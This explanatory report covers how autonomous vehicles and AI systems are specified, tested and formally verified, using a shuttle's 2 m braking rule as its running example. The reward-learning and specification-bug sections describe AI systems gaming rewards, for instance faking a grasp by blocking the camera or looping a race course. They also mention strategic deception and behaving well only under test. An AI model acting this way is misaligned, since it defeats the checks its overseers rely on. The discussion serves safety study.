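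A specification should also cover what happens when an assumption fails. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required. Detecting the problem does not settle whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, so somebody has to specify the fallback. In his slides *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025), who founded a company that sells verification tools for autonomous vehicles, recommends also testing at the edge of the operating conditions, for example when snow starts to fall on a vehicle whose operating conditions exclude snow.

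### The rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about what happens over time, with operators for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Signal temporal logic* applies these operators to measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and allows time limits. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, the shuttle's rule is:

G (d ≥ 2)

The G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment of the run". The operator F, for "finally", means "at some moment", and a subscript sets a time limit. "Whenever an obstacle is within 20 m, the brakes come on within half a second" becomes:

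G (d ≤ 20 → F<sub>[0, 0.5]</sub> braking)

A writer using the notation has to settle details that English leaves open. For example, the formula for "The shuttle brakes for obstacles" needs a distance and a deadline, which the sentence doesn't give.

Engineers do not always have to write the formulas by hand. The workshop report describes how engineers working on a robot that grasps debris in space wrote 20 requirements using FRET. This tool accepts a restricted form of English in which words about time have precise meanings. The engineers then deliberately introduced faults, and monitoring programs detected them while the robot was running. The requirements had seemed satisfactory in simulation, but physical tests revealed hardware limitations that had not shown up there.

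### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic can also assign a run a number, its *robustness score*, which measures how comfortably the run satisfied a formula or how badly it violated it. For the shuttle's rule, the score is the minimum over time of (distance − 2):

ρ = min<sub>t</sub> (d(t) − 2)

Here are two runs with four distance readings each.

| Reading | Run A: distance | Run A: distance − 2 | Run B: distance | Run B: distance − 2 |
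|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 18 | 20 m | 18 |
| 2 | 12 m | 10 | 12 m | 10 |
| 3 | 7 m | 5 | 5 m | 3 |
| 4 | 5 m | 3 | 0 m | −2 |
| **Score** | | **+3** | | **−2** |

Run A satisfied the rule with 3 m to spare. Run B broke it by 2 m, and its last distance was zero, so the shuttle hit the obstacle.

"Always" means the rule must hold at the first reading and the second and so on, so its score is the minimum over all the readings. "Eventually" joins the readings with "or" instead, so its score is the maximum. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) builds up scores in this way from simple comparisons. A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, but a score of exactly zero is inconclusive. For example, a shuttle that stops exactly 2 m away scores zero even though it has met the rule as written.

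Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved that a positive score gives a margin within which all of a run's readings can change and the run will still satisfy the formula. If the track's measuring equipment is accurate to 0.5 m, run A certainly passed, but a run that scored +0.2 might have been a violation. They illustrate the margin with two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they fall below −10. Both signals pass, but the Toyota slides score them at 5 and 0.5, and a little noise is enough to make the second fail.

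The same paper deals with what happens between readings. If the equipment measures the distance ten times a second, a shuttle moving at no more than 10 m/s can get at most 1 m closer to a stationary obstacle between readings. A score of +3 at the readings therefore means a true score of at least +2. With one reading a second, the distance could change by 10 m between readings, so the readings alone would not show whether the shuttle had obeyed the rule.

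Engineers can also search for violations by looking for runs with lower and lower scores. But the score measures only what the formula includes. Distance cannot fall below zero, so a gentle nudge and a collision at full speed both score −2. A run that breaks the rule for an instant can score the same as one that breaks it for a minute. If the makers care how severe an impact is, they need another requirement that covers speed.

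### Choosing the oracle

Once the rule is a formula, a program can serve as the test oracle. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that turns a formula into a monitor, which reads times and measured values and computes the score. The monitor can work on a recording or while the system is running. During a run, it cannot evaluate a requirement about the future until the time limit has passed, so the verdict on the braking formula would arrive half a second late.

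The monitor still needs a measurement of the distance. If this comes from the shuttle's own detector, a pedestrian the detector misses will not affect the score, and the monitor could record a collision as a pass. On a test track, engineers can measure the distance with separate equipment, and in a simulation they can read it from the simulator. On a public street, they may have no independent measurement. The workshop report warns that complete ground truth, a reliable record of what was there, may be unavailable in such settings. It recommends writing requirements for testability into the specification from the start.

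A run can also pass without testing anything. The braking formula applies only when an obstacle is within 20 m, so a drive along an empty road satisfies it automatically. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one run the request never reaches 3, so the system doesn't have to respond, yet the ordinary score is +1, which looks like a modest pass. Their tool also offers a score that treats the inputs as fixed and measures how far the outputs are from a violation. This score is infinity for the same run, which shows that the run didn't test the rule.

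The makers can also use scores to detect a shuttle that obeys the 2 m rule by standing in its depot all day. They could add a requirement that the shuttle come within 5 m of its next stop within 20 minutes. If it stays parked 800 m from the stop, it scores 5 − 800 = −795 on that requirement. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the lower of their two scores, so the parked shuttle fails.

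### Data in place of a definition

The formula G (d ≥ 2) depends on a prior definition of an obstacle. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image contains a pedestrian. Replacing the neural network with hand-written code would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the task itself.

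Developers use labelled data instead. They might require the detector to agree with human labels on at least 99% of 10,000 test images. That requirement is precise enough to check, but it covers only those images, whereas the 2 m rule applies to every possible run. The workshop report notes that such data are not guaranteed to represent the world in which the system will work. It mentions that a data set may underrepresent people carrying umbrellas, and that new kinds of road furniture may appear after developers have collected the data.

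The labels also reflect human decisions. One of the report's examples is a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus, which a system might mistake for a pedestrian crossing the road. Labellers need to know whether to mark such a picture, so their instructions are in effect part of the specification.

A percentage also counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is probably much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph speed limit, as the workshop participants point out. The derived requirement to detect obstacles by 17 m identifies the errors that matter most for the shuttle. Missing a person on a distant pavement may be harmless, but missing one 15 m ahead in the shuttle's path is not. Engineers still need labels to check for these errors, but they can weight the results by how each error would affect the vehicle.

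According to Hollander, developers who train a single network to do the whole driving task begin with little more than the instruction "Imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". They add scenarios and automatic checks as problems appear, and this growing collection becomes the specification. An outsider would therefore have to read the tests to learn what such a vehicle must do.

### Rewards and unwanted shortcuts

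In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The reward function captures only part of what the developers want, so the system can earn reward in ways they did not intend.

Suppose the shuttle earns 1 point for each metre it travels and loses 100 points each time it comes within 2 m of an obstacle. It averages 5 m/s. If a group of pedestrians would hold it up for 30 seconds, it would forgo 150 points by waiting but lose only 100 by passing within 2 m of them, so a shuttle that maximizes its points will squeeze past. The developers might respond by raising the penalty to 10,000 points. The shuttle could then learn to circle an empty car park all day, earning a point for every metre without carrying anybody.

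Hollander collects real cases of this kind. In a boat-racing game, the learner went in loops instead of racing. A robot meant to grasp an object faked the grasp by blocking the camera's view. A chatbot stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users tended to give more negative feedback than Americans.

A robustness score is more precise than an improvised reward, but it does not make the reward complete. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) treats a negative score as a negative reward when a robot's path enters a forbidden region. If developers rewarded the shuttle only for its score on the 2 m rule, it could earn a high reward by staying in the depot.

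### Behaviour documents for language models

AI chatbot companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents combine firm prohibitions, defaults that customers can change, and general guidance on weighing competing considerations.

Some instructions in a written specification for a language model are fairly easy to check, such as "Reply in the user's language". "Be honest but tactful" is much more open to dispute. If a novelist asks about a weak manuscript and the model answers that it "shows promise", one careful reader may call the answer kind and another may call it misleading. The developers can appoint human graders or use a second model as the grader, but the result then depends partly on the grader's judgement, so two teams using the same specification could pass different models.

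These documents leave room for judgment with good reason, because nobody can write a rule for every conversation, and rigid rules give bad answers in cases their authors did not foresee. As a result, "the model follows its constitution" is a much weaker claim than "the shuttle stayed 2 m away". Only parts of these documents are specifications by this report's definition.

### Missing and ambiguous requirements

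Engineers who verify robots and vehicles also find it difficult to specify judgement. Leahy and colleagues observe that we expect human decision makers to act "reasonably", but that reasonable behaviour is very hard to turn into requirements. An autonomous system also affects more people, including bystanders, than a conventional machine in a narrow setting, and these people have legal and ethical expectations.

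Even a precise requirement may be too high-level to check directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a limit of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming this with real driving data would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time. For conventional systems, engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, controls and other parts must be for the whole system to meet the limit. Leahy and colleagues think this method will have to change for systems that interpret scenes and make plans, and that researchers still need ways to check that the derived requirements are correct and complete.

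*Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of an earlier series of workshops, had already called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. It proposed that researchers agree on shared sets of requirements, which could drive progress as data sets do in machine learning. It also said it was unclear how to establish the specifications for certifying an autonomous system.

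The 2026 workshop report suggests that the problem remains. It lists "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among the properties that are hard to define, along with being polite and letting people pass when culturally appropriate. It calls for new specification languages for perception, and its roadmap places languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees 10 to 20 years away. These are the views of researchers who work on such languages, and companies are already deploying autonomous vehicles without waiting for the languages. Still, the researchers' views are a reason to ask which requirements a manufacturer used and who wrote them.

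### Hollander's argument about specification bugs

Hollander defines a *spec bug* as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one real case, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot could be unsafe while standing still. The shuttle's exception for standing still would also let it block someone this way.

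He describes such bugs as obvious after discovery but impossible to list in advance, and suspects they are the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. That ranking is uncertain because the slides contain examples rather than counts, and because his company sells tools for finding these bugs. The examples show how varied the bugs can be. In one, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and soldiers called a fatal air strike on their own position.

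Hollander extends the argument to *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. In his view, many misalignments are specification bugs. The people who forgot the wheelchair user settled for a simpler, bad solution because the situation never occurred to them, not because they were trying to cheat. A learner that loops round a racecourse has likewise found a shortcut that nobody ruled out. He argues that developers can mostly fix this kind of misalignment by repeatedly searching for such shortcuts and automatically penalizing them in training, because the system will often learn the general lesson.

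The argument is weakest in its claim that the lesson "often" generalizes, because how often it does is an empirical question that the slides don't answer. A learner might avoid only the shortcuts that the checks can detect, as the robot that blocked the camera did when it found a gap in what its trainers could see. The argument also depends on people recognizing a bad outcome when they see it, which is part of checking that a specification fits the need.

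Hollander excludes strategic deception, where a system deliberately misleads the people overseeing it, and the danger that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Engineers can add a missing requirement once a test exposes it, but a system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass, so they would not learn what to add.

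## Testing and what a set of passed tests shows

In 1969 Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference in Rome that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". He repeated the remark in his notes a year later, adding the word "never". Ladkin's chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* traces both wordings and explains the reasoning. A program that fails on some input can still pass every test if the testers leave that input out.

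Tests can prove a program correct only if they cover every possible input. Pezzè and Young accept such exhaustive testing as a legitimate "proof by cases", but show that it is impractical even for a program that only adds two 32-bit integers. Each integer has 2³² possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At one nanosecond per pair, the tests would take about 585 years. The book gives 30,000 years, an arithmetic error that does not affect the argument. The shuttle has far more possible inputs. One camera image consists of 1.8 million numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

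Testers therefore almost always work with a sample, and their conclusions depend on how they chose it.

### From clean runs to a limit on failure

Suppose the shuttle has a fixed probability p of breaking the 2 m rule on any one run. It passes one run with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. To get a limit on p, find the value at which a clean series would be a 5% fluke:

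(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.3%. After the manufacturer's 100 clean stops at a dummy pedestrian, the limit is about 3%, so the shuttle could still break its rule about once in 34 runs. Even within the 0.3% limit, a shuttle that brakes for something 200 times a day could break the rule about four times a week.

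The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such test series would finish without a failure. The probability that the shuttle is within the limit also depends on what the engineers believed before testing, so it may not be 95%. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the journal version of an earlier survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues, describes a Bayesian calculation that includes such beliefs. If the engineers considered every failure probability equally plausible at the start, the calculation again gives about 0.3%. Engineers who had seen several similar shuttles fail should get a higher figure.

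The limit also depends on the formula. The survey also gives Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is very loose when failures are rare. For the same 1,000 clean runs, it gives a limit of 4.3%, so two honest reports on the same tests could give limits that differ by a factor of 14.

### When the limit applies

The 0.3% limit holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the engineers do their 1,000 runs over 20 days, 50 a day, and clean the shuttle's camera lens each morning. If the state of the lens alone determines whether the shuttle fails, each day's 50 runs amount to about one test, and the limit is closer to 14%.

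The system also has to stay the same. Strictly, a software update sets the count back to zero, and so does repairing a fault that the tests exposed. Engineers have some grounds for keeping the old runs if they can show that an update doesn't affect braking, but they have to make that argument separately. Butler and Finelli add that engineers need even more tests if the failure probability changes during operation, because they have to estimate it for each stage of a mission.

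The assumption that fails most easily, I think many testers would agree, is that the sample matches real use.

Suppose the sun is low behind the pedestrian in 5% of real approaches, and the shuttle fails a fifth of those. Its real failure probability is then at least 1%, more than three times the limit, but engineers who test only at midday will never see these failures.

### Road miles and flying hours

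The same arithmetic works for miles or hours if failures occur at a constant rate. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

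Civil aviation sets much stricter targets. Some aircraft equipment must have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a requirement that prompted *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993). By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate this, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

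Butler and Finelli consider a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether engineers could extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs, instead of waiting. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures. It implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

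Faster testing helps most with systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target requires over a million years of testing for a controller that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. Flight controls are at the fast end of this range. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle are accurate. Running more tests will not correct an oracle that overlooks one violation in a hundred.

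Standards do not yet fully reflect these results. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, while another part states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Targets have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each time it had to act, while a later reactor design called for 10⁻⁹.

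Littlewood and Strigini defend attaching probabilities to design faults, which some engineers conclude nobody should do. They argue that people who disagree about which practices make systems safer are disagreeing about how often those systems will fail, so they need probabilities to settle the matter. They also reject a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can demonstrate, though other writers attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

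### Choosing which cases to run

Random sampling from expected use is the only usual method that leads directly to the 3/n limit. But it finds rare failures slowly, so engineers combine it with other methods.

| Method | How engineers choose cases | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | in proportion to expected use | a failure probability below about 3/n, at 95% confidence |
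| Coverage criteria | to reach every part of the code or every region of a set of situations | the tests reached those parts or regions |
| Scenario tests | from known hazards and past faults | the system handled those scenarios |
| Falsification | by searching for a violation | little, unless engineers can quantify what the search covered |

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage shows that much of the code is untested, but high coverage is weaker evidence of thorough testing, because a statement can work for one value and fail for another. For example, a single test can cover a statement that adds two integers while leaving every other pair of integers untested. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, since most networks apply the same arithmetic to every image, and one image may execute nearly all the code.

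Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well tests cover the possible situations, rather than the code. In a simple case, the situations can be drawn as a square chart with a pedestrian's walking speed on one axis, the distance at which they step out on the other, and a dot for each test. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest circle that fits on the chart without containing a dot. *Star discrepancy* is the largest difference between a region's share of the dots and its share of the area. If 70 of 100 tests fall in one quarter of the chart, the difference there is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, so the testers have neglected the other three quarters.

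The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values grows rapidly with the number of quantities that describe a situation. Two quantities with ten values each require 100 tests, while eight require 100 million. One practical rule is to stop when further tests hardly increase coverage. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it doesn't show that the untested combinations are safe.

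In scenario testing, people who know the hazards choose the situations to test, which might include a child running out between parked cars, a cyclist without lights, and the van that exposed a fault last year. The tests are good for checking that an old fault has not returned. But because experts choose scenarios for their difficulty or importance, a shuttle that passes 95 out of 100 does not necessarily have a 5% failure rate on the street.

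A sensible plan is to use scenarios and falsification while the design is still changing, since engineers can fix the failures they find. Once they have frozen the design, they can use the remaining test budget for random runs and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Falsification step by step

Engineers usually search for failures in simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this as the de facto approach for driving systems, because physical tests face severe limits of time, resources and law. The search has four steps:

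1. Write down the property, such as the 2 m rule.
2. Choose the disturbances the search may vary, and their ranges.
3. Run the simulation and calculate a cost that falls as the system gets closer to a violation. The robustness score is a common choice.
4. Use the costs so far to choose the next disturbances, and repeat until a run violates the property or the budget runs out.

Suppose the search may vary the strength of the shuttle's brakes and the distance at which it detects an obstacle. The shuttle travels at 10 m/s and its reaction time is half a second.

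| Run | Detection distance | Braking | Gap after stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 5.0 m/s² | 5.0 m | +3.0 |
| 2 | 19 m | 5.0 m/s² | 4.0 m | +2.0 |
| 3 | 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | 3.9 m | +1.9 |
| 4 | 19 m | 4.5 m/s² | 2.9 m | +0.9 |
| 5 | 18 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0.5 m | −1.5 |

Runs 2 and 3 show that both changes lower the score, so the search combines them and then makes them larger. The fifth run violates the rule. Detection at 18 m would have been safe with full braking, and braking at 4 m/s² would have been safe with detection at 20 m, so engineers who varied one figure at a time over these ranges would have missed the failure. Braking at 4 m/s² breaks the dry-road assumption, so the engineers could respond by improving the shuttle or by keeping it off damp streets.

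Real searches are harder because disturbances can change at every moment. If a pedestrian can do one of five things at each of 100 time steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 10⁷⁰. The search can also get stuck at a run where every small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a worse run so that the search may escape. Other methods build a tree of partial runs and extend it into situations not yet visited.

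The property being tested has to be one that a single run can violate, such as "The shuttle never comes within 2 m of an obstacle." No single run can violate "The shuttle eventually reaches its next stop," because a shuttle that has not arrived when the run ends might still arrive later. Adding a 20-minute deadline makes this property testable, since a run can then violate it.

Testers also cannot freely choose what a car's cameras and other sensors receive, because this depends on where the car is and what surrounds it. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead makes small changes to the environment, one at a time, and simulates again only what each change affects. On a simulated car that used a neural network to avoid obstacles, the method found failing drives with fewer test inputs than methods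 that sample one complete input after another. Its designers made this comparison on one simulated system, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search that can change the environment in any way will often find failures that nobody can learn from. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. The paper's method looks for the most likely path to a failure. It needs a model of each disturbance's probability, which engineers build from data or expert knowledge.

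The search uses reinforcement learning. At each time step it picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. These logarithms are negative, so unlikely disturbances reduce the total reward more than likely ones. A run that ends without a failure receives a large extra penalty. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

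Suppose the shuttle can hit someone in two ways. In the first, a pedestrian sprints into its path, with a probability of 1 in 100 million. In the second, a pedestrian steps out (1 in 100), the detector reacts late (1 in 50) and the road is damp (1 in 20). If these events are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 100,000. The total log-probabilities are −18.4 and −11.5, so the search selects the second collision. The second is also more useful to find, because engineers can improve a slow detector.

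Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots when aircraft come too close to each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system called TCAS. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines failure for this problem as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator modelled sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated for the search to control each part directly, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. Seeds are the starting numbers that determine which random events occur.

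The researchers simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel to look for encounters in which only ACAS X, the newer system, failed. The search found near mid-air collisions, and the team reported its results to the ACAS X developers while they could still change the design. The results identify likely ways for the system to fail in the simulator, but they don't give its failure rate, because a thousand fairly unlikely paths to failure can together be more probable than the single most likely one.

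### Importance sampling

Measuring a system's failure probability p by plain random testing takes many runs when p is small. In n runs, the expected number of failures is np, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes about 10⁸ runs, or just over three years on one computer at one second per run. Showing only that p is below 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence, takes about 3 million runs, provided none fails.

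*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure probability to account for this. Suppose a shuttle fails when, and only when, its detector reacts late and the road is icy. If these conditions are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶.

1. The engineers choose a new distribution, in which each event happens half the time. A quarter of the runs now fail.
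2. They give each failing run a weight, its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Here this is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.25, or 4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. They add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by the total number of runs. With 250 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

A relative error of 10% now takes about 300 runs instead of 100 million. The example overstates the method's benefit, because the engineers already knew what caused the failures. In theory, a perfect distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability the engineers are trying to find.

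The *cross-entropy method* approaches that distribution in stages. Engineers start near the real distribution, run a batch of simulations, and shift the distribution towards the runs that came closest to failure, typically the worst 1% to 20%. They repeat this until failures are common. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) instead fit a statistical model that predicts where the system will fail, and use its predictions to choose the next simulations.

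Importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability of failure if the new distribution leaves out a kind of failure. Suppose the shuttle also fails when a cyclist comes the wrong way round a particular corner, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the new distribution never includes such a cyclist. The estimate will still be 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the true figure, and the engineers will not be able to detect the error from the results. They therefore have to give every disturbance that could cause a failure a nonzero probability in the new distribution.

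### Whether testing can give a guarantee

Random testing can bound the probability of failure under stated assumptions. After 1,000 clean runs that meet the assumptions, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the shuttle breaks its rule in no more than 0.3% of runs drawn from the same distribution. Dijkstra's remark still holds, because the bound never reaches zero. People who work with proofs sometimes object that testing gives no guarantee, and they are right about any particular input that nobody has tried.

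If a falsification tool completes 10,000 simulations without a violation, we can't divide 3 by 10,000 and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The calculation doesn't apply because the tool chose each run based on the results of earlier ones, and without regard to how often such situations occur. It might have run most of its simulations on similar, harmless situations. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on these methods lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

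Engineers can get some evidence of how often the search misses faults by planting faults in copies of the shuttle's software. If they plant 50 different faults and the search finds them all, then by the 3/n rule it probably misses no more than about 6% of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the search may miss a larger share of them.

Engineers can draw a stronger conclusion if they know how fast the score can change between tests. With everything else fixed, the shuttle's gap shrinks by 1 m for every metre of detection distance it loses. If they test at every whole metre from 18 m to 25 m, no distance in that range is more than half a metre from a test. If the lowest score is +1, every distance in between scores at least +0.5, so the shuttle obeys the rule throughout the range. The eight tests cover infinitely many distances, but only because the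 engineers have a proven limit on how fast the score changes. They rarely have such a limit for a neural network, where a slight change in the image can change the output completely.

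## Formal verification and what its guarantee covers

Engineers who know how fast the shuttle's score can change can draw conclusions about distances they never tested. Formal verification does this for every case at once, using a mathematical argument instead of a sample of runs. Its guarantees all have the same form:

If the assumptions A hold, every behaviour of the modelled system satisfies the property φ.

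For the shuttle, the property φ is the 2 m rule, the model is a set of equations for the shuttle's motion, and the assumptions A include the braking figure. If the model describes the shuttle accurately, a correct proof guarantees that no run meeting the assumptions will break the rule, including runs nobody thought to test. A thousand clean test runs can't guarantee this, because the next run could still fail.

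A formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but when an assumption is false, the proof supports no conclusion either way. For example, if a proof that a shuttle stops in time assumes the road is not icy, the shuttle may well still stop in time on ice, but the proof does not show that it will.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose one engineer assumes the shuttle detects every obstacle at 20 m, and another assumes its sensors detect nothing beyond 15 m. No run with an obstacle can satisfy both, so a tool can prove that every such run is safe and also that every such run ends in a crash. Engineers can guard against this by having the tool find at least one run that meets all the assumptions.

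### Proving the shuttle's rule

Suppose the shuttle travels at no more than 10 m/s, detects a stationary obstacle from at least 20 m away, starts braking within half a second, and then slows down at a rate of at least *a* until it stops. To stay 2 m clear of the obstacle, it must stop within 18 m.

1. During its reaction time it travels at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 m.
2. While braking it travels at most 10²/(2a) = 50/a metres.
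3. It therefore obeys the rule if 5 + 50/a ≤ 18, which means that a must be at least 50/13, or about 3.85 m/s².

On a dry road, where the brakes achieve 5 m/s², the shuttle stops within 15 m and leaves a gap of at least 5 m.

These lines cover infinitely many runs, so nobody has to test individual cases such as a shuttle that travels at 7.3 m/s and reacts in 0.41 seconds. A lower speed, a quicker reaction, earlier detection or harder braking can only make the final gap larger. The gap to a stationary obstacle also never grows while the shuttle approaches it, so if the final gap is large enough, every earlier one was too.

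The proof also gives engineers a minimum braking deceleration of 3.85 m/s², which a hundred stops on a dry track would not have revealed. They now know how much braking the vehicle can lose, but they would have to measure whether real roads always allow 3.85 m/s². The figure also helps explain the failure that the search found in simulation. Braking at 4 m/s² was sufficient, but detection at 18 m was later than the proof assumes.

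The algebra in this proof is correct, but the proof does not cover pedestrians who are walking. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s. The shuttle takes 2.5 seconds to stop on a dry road, and in that time the pedestrian covers 3.75 m, so the gap shrinks from 5 m to 1.25 m and the shuttle breaks its rule. To cover this case, engineers have to add the walking speed to the model and prove the rule again. The new proof would require the shuttle to detect such a pedestrian from 20.75 m away.

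### Theorem proving, model checking and reachability analysis

A proof by hand is practical here because the model contains only a few numbers. For larger systems, engineers use software tools, most of which fall into three families.

In *theorem proving*, people state the system and the property as mathematics and construct a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression library. Its main theorem is that compressing a file smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns exactly the original file. No set of tests could establish this for every file. But the theorem doesn't cover the size of the compressed file, so a program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

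Theorem proving has traditionally needed a lot of expert labour. Kim Morrison, who works on the proof assistant Lean, built lean-zip with the AI system Claude Code in about two months and about 660 sessions. One project by an expert cannot show how much less labour proofs now need in general, but it suggests that they may become practical for more software.

In *model checking*, a tool explores every state a model can reach. Suppose the shuttle's controller has three modes (driving, braking and stopped), its doors are open or closed, and an obstacle is present or absent. That makes 12 possible states. The property to check is that the doors are open only when the shuttle has stopped. The tool starts from the initial state, adds every state the controller could move to next, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state in which the shuttle is moving with its doors open,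 it prints the steps that led there. Otherwise the property holds for runs of any length, since a longer run can only revisit states the tool has already checked.

The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Each extra on/off signal can double it, so adding 30 signals to this small controller could produce nearly 13 billion states. Model checking therefore works best on a system's decision rules, with the physical details left out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the Care-O-bot, a household robot whose behaviours consist of high-level rules. Researchers used model checking to verify properties of its decision-making and gave users some help verifying behaviours they had defined themselves.

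*Reachability analysis* suits systems that move continuously and so have infinitely many states. The tool calculates with sets of values instead of single ones. Suppose the shuttle's speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, its braking is between 3.9 and 5 m/s², it always takes half a second to react, and the obstacle is 20 m away. The slowest shuttle with the best brakes stops 7.4 m from the obstacle, and the fastest with the worst brakes stops 2.2 m from it. Every other combination of speed and braking gives a distance between these two, so the shuttle meets the rule in every case.

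For more complicated motion, tools often cannot calculate the exact set, so they calculate a larger one that certainly contains it. If the tool had widened this range by half a metre at each end, it would have reported gaps from 1.7 to 7.9 m and could not have confirmed the 2 m rule, even though all these shuttles obey it.

| Method | What engineers supply | What they get back | When to choose it |
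|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | definitions, the property, and a proof or hints towards one | a checked proof, or the step that fails | the property is general and justifies a lot of expert work |
| Model checking | a model with a manageable number of states, and usually a temporal-logic formula | confirmation, or a run that breaks the property | the risk lies in modes, messages and the order of events |
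| Reachability analysis | equations of motion, starting states and limits on disturbances | a set containing every state the system can get into | the risk lies in speeds, distances and other continuous quantities |

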